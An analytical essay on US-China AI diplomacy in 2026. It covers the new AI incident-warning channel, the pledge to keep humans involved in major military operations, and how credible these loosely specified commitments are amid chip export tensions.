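Officials from the United States and China met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. In September 2026 the two countries held the first AI dialogue within their regular trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month President Xi Jinping visited Washington, and the two governments announced further talks and a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after President Trump's preferred name for the technology, while China's State Council wrote "AI" throughout. Otherwise the two texts nearly match, each with one sentence on exchanging views about risks and benefits, one on meeting again in November and one on the warning channel.

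The announcement contained almost no terms. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that it did not give a starting date for the channel, define an incident or specify what information the two sides would share. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides also expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

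Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This extends a statement that Xi and President Biden made in November 2024 about decisions to use nuclear weapons. The promise is believable for now because neither leader has much reason to hand such a decision to a machine. That could change if machines became so fast that waiting for a human meant losing. Outsiders would struggle to detect a breach, and Bessent did not define "major".

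The incident channel also depends on each government's promise to warn the other when something goes wrong. A government would be tempted to stay silent, because a warning might embarrass it or reveal what its models can do. The other side would often find out anyway if an AI system had broken into its networks, but it would probably never learn of an accident inside a laboratory, where an early warning would help most.

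Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that each government would first need a domestic system requiring its companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to share with each other, and would probably need technical staff to do so. California already requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but to a state agency. Triolo also thinks the channel will last only if it protects sensitive information.

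A channel is useful only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defence minister, and China refused. Operators of the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 regularly exchange test messages. A weekly test message on the AI channel would take almost no effort and would show both governments whether it still worked.

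Reputation makes the arrangement more believable, since both presidents endorsed it in public, and the exchange on testing would begin mutual checking if it goes ahead. Patell and Guest think continuing diplomacy provides some evidence that a government's aims have not shifted, so the repeated meetings help a little too. No announced term imposes a penalty, admits inspectors, makes either side's restraint conditional on the other's or removes an option. The two governments have not published a treaty or any procedure for leaving the arrangement. Neither promised to slow down, and The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) quotes Trump opposing "anything to control or stifle SI" on the day he met Xi.

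The United States also tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips three days before that meeting, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. China objected, but the talks went ahead. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship can bear. He also says that China is near enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. By Patell and Guest's reasoning, that belief makes a modest arrangement more useful, because China would need reassurance only while it expected to be behind. Trump's claim that the United States leads the world in "superintelligence" makes such an arrangement less useful, because it gives China more reason to expect a decisive American lead.

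The two presidents were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. They could agree there on a written definition of an incident and a deadline for reporting one, for example 24 hours after a government learns of it. Neither country would have to slow its laboratories, and if one failed to report a known attack, the other could tell that it had broken its promise.
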